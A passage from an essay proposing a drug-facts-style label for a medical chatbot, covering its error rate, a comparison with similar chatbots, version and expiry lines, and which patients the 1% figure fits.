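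Few people know whether 1% is good, so the label includes a comparison with similar chatbots, just as a drug facts box includes a placebo column. The label doesn't cover privacy, which should have its own result so that nobody confuses the two. It also leaves out advice to phone a pharmacist, because adding advice to the explanations made almost no difference in the trial of cholesterol and heartburn drugs. A regulator might reasonably include it anyway, given how dangerous an overdose can be.

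Few people would find out which version of the app they were running and compare it with the label, so the version and expiry lines would work better if users did not have to check them. The company could be required to remove the label from the app as soon as it released version 3.3, and to show it again only after a new test.

A woman of 40 who takes two common medicines and has healthy kidneys could apply the 1% figure to her question. If a pharmacist would always catch a harmful dose, calling one is worthwhile for her whenever such a dose would be more than 100 times as bad as the trouble of calling. The man of 74 can't use that figure, because he takes seven medicines and has weak kidneys. DoseHelper's answer to him might sound just as confident, but the second line of the label gives him a reason to phone the pharmacist before taking the dose.
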